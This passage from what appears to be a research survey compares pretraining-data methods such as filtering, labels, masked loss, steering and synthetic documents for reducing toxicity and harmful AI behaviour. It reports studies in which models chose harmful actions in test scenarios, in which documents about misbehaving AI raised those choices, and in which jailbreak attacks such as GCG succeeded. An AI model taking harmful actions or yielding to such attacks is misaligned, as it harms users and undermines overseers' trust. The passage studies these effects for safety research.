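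### Early and late training with equal amounts of data

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared early and late training without a difference in quantity. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of their pretraining documents, judging each document against a set of written principles. One model saw the comments throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but both learned to predict exactly the same tokens. The models had 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens and then received identical instruction tuning.

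The early model did better on questions about the principles, scoring 14 percentage points higher on the harder ones. It also chose the risky option 19 points less often in moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. These advantages were only about 7 and 4 points in smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens. At both sizes, however, the late model was at least as good at resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers.

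The learning rate might explain the early model's lead on the dilemmas, but the quantity of comments cannot. The learning rate normally falls during the cooldown, the final stage of pretraining, so the late model probably learned from the comments in smaller steps. The early model's lead also appeared only when the instruction-tuning data resembled the comments, and not with ordinary instruction data.

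Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model got worse on the principles and the dilemmas, but the early model kept its lead. On one set of direct harmful requests, attack success rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% in every model. Repeating a small amount of safety data was therefore more useful than early training for getting models to refuse harmful requests.

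Early exposure also helps models retain ordinary subject matter. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), Feng, Ghosal and colleagues trained 135-million-parameter models on a fixed amount of music text, divided between pretraining and a later specialized phase. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text at the end of the specialized phase, but this ability declined less when the researchers later finetuned them on chemistry. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division puts some of the text in each phase.

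This indirectly supports the second premise of the Fresh Start Hypothesis. If text about music is harder to erase when a model is trained on it early, the same may be true of insults, although the study did not test undesirable text. It also means that two models with equal scores can differ after further training. Korbak and colleagues measured their models without such later finetuning, so they may have missed a further advantage of starting early.

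Tice and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that intervening late in training can be enough. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When these documents made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the models chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without them. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can improve an existing model without pretraining it again.

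This result seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' study, where late training did not improve the model's responses to dilemmas. The content of the documents may explain the difference. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of the main test scenarios, showing an AI system making the right choice in a similar situation. Minder and colleagues' comments set out general principles, which the model then had to apply to unfamiliar dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach responses to situations like those in the data, while broader changes in behaviour may need earlier training. Late training also worked well for refusals, which fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of data in both early and late training of the same models.

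## Whether a model must see undesirable text to avoid it

Several of the experiments so far count against simply deleting undesirable text. Conditional training kept all of it and did best overall in the Korbak comparison. In Safety Pretraining, the model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests after benign finetuning than the model trained on everything (43.8% against 38.8%). These results suggest a general argument for keeping bad examples and labelling them:

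1. To avoid a kind of text, a model must represent it, meaning that its internal activations must differ between that kind of text and others.
2. To represent it, the model must train on examples of it.
3. A label lets the model learn from an example without adopting it as its normal way of writing, whereas a penalty says only which token to avoid.
4. Labelled bad examples therefore work better than either deletion or penalties.

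Maini and colleagues explain their result with something like the first two steps, and Korbak and colleagues' account of conditional training resembles the third. Some evidence supports each step, but each needs qualification.

### What avoidance requires

A model can avoid insults without representing them. If other words always follow "Goodbye, my dear" in the training text, the model learns to give those words a high probability, and "idiot" stays improbable for the same reason as an unrelated word like "carburettor". This was enough for the filtered models in the Korbak comparison to come first or second on unprompted text in all three tasks. On personal data and Python style, they were also among the most robust to adversarial prompts.

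A model needs a representation of undesirable text if it has to react to such text. A model that moderates comments has to distinguish abuse from disagreement, and an assistant that refuses some requests has to distinguish them from the rest. A developer who wants to suppress toxicity by editing the model's activations also needs to find something in them that corresponds to toxicity.

Even then, a model that can distinguish safe from unsafe text may still write unsafe text. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the models whose internal representations best separated the two were usually not the ones that wrote the safest text under ordinary sampling.

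*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* provided early evidence that filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognizing it. The researchers filtered the pretraining text of 1.5-billion-parameter models at several toxicity thresholds. Models trained with the strictest filters produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, led to the best identification on every dataset. The inverse filter also shrank the corpus, so a shortage of text cannot explain the pattern.

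In another of the paper's experiments, removing all the Pile's books, which contain a lot of strong language, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and identification of toxic text by only 1.3%, relative to the full corpus. The researchers finetuned every model on labelled toxic text before testing identification, which probably narrowed the differences. Prabhumoye and colleagues, however, saw no harm to identification from a milder filter that replaced the discarded text with clean text.

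### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether pretraining on toxic text makes a model easier to correct later. They pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4, a web corpus that contains little toxic text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and the largest corpus had 25.7 billion tokens. Nothing in the training text marked the posts as toxic.

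The researchers expected the posts to help because of how networks store concepts. A network usually has more concepts to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Writing v_i for the direction of concept i, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

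If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, shifting the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from informality, which makes the model's casual writing worse. With an overlap of 0.2, the same shift does much less damage. Li and colleagues trained a toy network to store 12 simple patterns in four dimensions. A pattern that was rare in the training data started out more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced its entanglement to about their level.

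The researchers looked for a similar effect in the OLMo models by training a linear classifier on each of the 384 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier tokens) to recognize toxic text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, but more of its heads produced highly accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most for the next step, in which the researchers steered the models away from toxicity during generation by shifting the activations of 30 selected heads.

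The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The Perspective API rates toxicity from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a collection of prompts about minority groups. The last column gives the average loss on ordinary web text, where higher means worse predictions.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
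| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as one would expect from MLE. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength. The benefit was greatest with 10% 4chan text. With more, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

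Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison is between settings with similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model does much better. With weak steering, it scores 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model scores 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears under heavier steering, where the 4chan model scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on ToxiGen texts, so the steering may work particularly well on that benchmark.

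Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave a clearer result. After the same DPO training, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, with almost equal losses of 2.71 and 2.73. After supervised finetuning, the difference was much smaller, at 28.0 against 25.8. The 10% model's advantage therefore depends on how the developer corrects the model, though it does not require steering.

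The evidence on adversarial prompts is weaker. Under the GCG attack, strongly steered models complied with 46% of 200 harmful requests after clean pretraining and 38.5% after pretraining with 4chan text. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, both models complied with at least 80%.

The 4chan posts also gave the models more text and more varied language, which might have helped even if the posts had been polite. Wang and colleagues controlled for this in their own experiment by adding only harmless Reddit sentences, which did not improve recognition of toxic text. Exposure to toxic text itself therefore probably matters.

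Strong steering more than halved the toxicity of Li and colleagues' clean model, so that model must already have represented toxicity to some extent. It could have learned to do so from the few toxic passages left in C4, or from harmless text about hostility. The experiment therefore supports the claim that more toxic examples sharpen a model's representation of toxicity, but not the stronger claim that a model cannot form one from a well-filtered corpus.

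### Removing knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* reports much better results from filtering. The researchers removed documents on hazardous biology from the pretraining text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. On questions where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, with no visible loss in other subjects. Finetuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. That finetuning ran for 10,000 steps, while existing safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the resistance comes from the missing information itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, so it is uncertain how durable the protection is.

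These models avoided giving hazardous answers because they did not know them, so they did not have to recognize that the questions were hazardous. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could find it and use it. They could evidently process text on the subject without training on the documents the filter removed, perhaps by relying on what they had learned from ordinary biology. However, the questions were designed to be easy for anyone with the passage, so they did not test deep understanding.

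The researchers suggest that filtering works differently for knowledge and for propensities, or tendencies to behave a certain way. Knowledge in this sense is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a model that has never seen a particular laboratory result is unlikely to guess it. A propensity such as rudeness needs no precise information, because a model can build an insult from words found in novels, news reports and dictionaries. On this view, filtering can be a lasting way to keep a model from having certain knowledge, but a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to resist it reliably.

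They describe this as speculation, and it rests partly on comparing studies that used different models, filters and tests. They also ran some tests on Maini and colleagues' models, and those pretrained on filtered text were not consistently harder to finetune toward harmful behaviour than those pretrained on unfiltered text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

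The distinction between knowledge and propensity also applies within the personal-data task in the Korbak comparison. Reproducing a real person's telephone number requires knowledge, whereas writing something that looks like a telephone number is a propensity that a model can learn from any contact page. A model that never trained on a given ten-digit number has about one chance in ten billion of producing it by guessing the digits at random. The scorer counted both real and invented numbers as leaks, although only real ones harm anyone. Filtering should therefore protect privacy better than the task's misalignment scores suggest, provided that it catches every copy of a number.

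### Recognizing a subject by its absence

A developer might still want a model to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, instead of making up answers. The argument for keeping bad examples implies that filtering would make this harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered text, turned the largest into chat models, and trained those to refuse medical questions while answering other requests.

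| Treatment of medical text in pretraining | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of other requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens replaced with a placeholder | about twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Tokens left in the context but masked in the loss | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Whole documents removed | only slightly more frequent than refusals of other requests | frequent |

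The model with the least exposure to medical words was the best at refusing medical questions. The researchers suggest that it only had to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it had not, so unfamiliar tokens were enough to indicate a medical question. Their measurements of the models' activations fit this explanation. Linear classifiers could tell medical from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in the filtered models they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

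Document filtering may have failed because it leaves scattered medical terms in documents that are mostly about other topics. The model then trains on some of the vocabulary, which blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text.

This is a counterexample to the claim that a model must train on examples of a kind of text to represent it. The researchers do not expect it to carry over to toxicity, though, because the words in toxic text also occur in harmless text. Even if a filter removed every insult, a model would still train on every word in "Goodbye, my dear idiot", including "idiot" in sentences such as "I felt like an idiot". To recognize the insult, the model would have to learn what the words mean together, and it would probably need examples to do that.

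### Text about misbehaving AI systems

Tice and colleagues studied a propensity that filtering did reduce. Besides the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems, they trained one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and another on text with added documents in which AI systems misbehave. Where documents were added, they made up about 1% of the training text. The models then chose between a harmful and a harmless action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had written synthetic documents to match only one of the two sets of scenarios.

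| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matching scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI cut harmful choices by about a third in the matching scenarios and by almost half in the others. Filtering can therefore change a propensity, which is evidence against a simple rule that it works only for knowledge. Before any correction, Li and colleagues' clean model also wrote less toxic text than the models whose training data included 4chan posts. The proposed distinction is more plausible for safeguards that must withstand finetuning or attack.

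The documents about misbehaving AI carried no label or penalty, and harmful choices rose from 45% to 51% in the scenarios that matched them. Such a rise would be expected if models imitate unlabelled examples, but it was small and did not extend to the other scenarios. Random guessing would produce the harmful choice 50% of the time, so the result does not show that the model preferred harm.

After the same instruction tuning and DPO, the model trained on more text about misbehaving AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. The model trained on documents about good behaviour still did better than both.

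Those documents do contain some bad behaviour. They often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses something else. The text therefore includes the judgement that a control token would otherwise supply. It also shows what to do instead, which neither a "bad" label nor a penalty does. The refusal dialogues in Safety Pretraining have the same structure.

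Tice and colleagues also combined the two approaches, removing ordinary discussion of AI and adding the documents about good behaviour. This worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Once the model had these documents, training on the web's unlabelled accounts of misbehaving AI apparently neither helped nor hurt. The documents also describe the harmful option that is rejected, so a version showing only good conduct would test whether the model needs to read about that option at all.

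### Whether the lesson comes from the label

Contrary to what the argument for labels assumes, a model can learn from unlabeled bad examples without copying them, as long as the objective does not reward it for predicting them. Wang and colleagues trained a model with masked loss, which provides neither a label nor a penalty. It recognized toxic comments better than a model trained on the same text in the standard way, and it wrote far less toxic text.

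Unlikelihood training penalizes flagged text but also leaves it in the context, so the model can learn from the acceptable text after it, as it does under masked loss. This would explain why Wang and colleagues' unlikelihood model also recognized toxic text better than the standard model.

Labels contributed to these results, but only after pretraining. To measure recognition, Wang and colleagues used 8,000 labelled comments to train a classifier on the model's activations. Li and colleagues used a similar number to find which attention heads responded to toxicity. If the model has already learned to process toxic text differently, a few thousand labels are enough to locate the difference, so a developer who only needs recognition does not have to label billions of tokens before pretraining.

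Li and colleagues also compared their approach with Prabhumoye and colleagues' plain-English labels. With the "non-toxic" label at generation, the labelled model scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The model trained with unlabelled 4chan posts did better on all three measures when weakly steered (16.3, 20.1 and 2.65). The comparison is fair to labels only if the labelled model saw as much toxic text as the steered one. Both models also trained on less than a tenth as much text as Prabhumoye and colleagues' largest runs, where labels cut toxicity by more than half, and a model may need many examples to learn what a label means. The result gives reason to doubt that labels are always the best way to use toxic text, but it does not show that they work badly.

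Masking is a poor substitute for deletion when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns from the masked text. In the medical experiment, the largest models needed roughly four times as much finetuning text to match the unfiltered model if the researchers had replaced the medical tokens as they did if the researchers had only masked them. The masked models had presumably learned something about medicine from using the tokens as context, which is also how masked text helps a model recognize insults.

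### The version of the argument that survives

Training on labelled bad examples does not always work better than deleting or penalising them. Deletion is the better choice for precise, dangerous knowledge, especially in models with public weights, because a conditionally trained model learns the information and could reveal it to anyone who removes the label. Penalties sometimes suppress undesirable text more strongly than labels do. In the Korbak comparison, unlikelihood training made the model most resistant to adversarial prompts on toxicity, although it also damaged the model's ordinary language. The case for labels over penalties is stronger if capability also matters.

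The evidence suggests that some exposure to a kind of behaviour in pretraining usually helps if a model will have to recognize it, refuse it or respond to later correction, especially when the behaviour has no distinctive vocabulary. Training also needs a way to separate learning about the behaviour from learning to imitate it, such as a control token, a masked loss, or documents that describe a bad choice and explain why someone rejected it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this separation came only after pretraining, through steering or DPO, and until then the model was more toxic than one trained on clean text.

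Among these options, a control token has two practical advantages, whether or not a model must see undesirable text to avoid it. The model still learns from harmless sentences that a strict scorer flags by mistake, and the developer can directly request better text without finetuning or steering the model.
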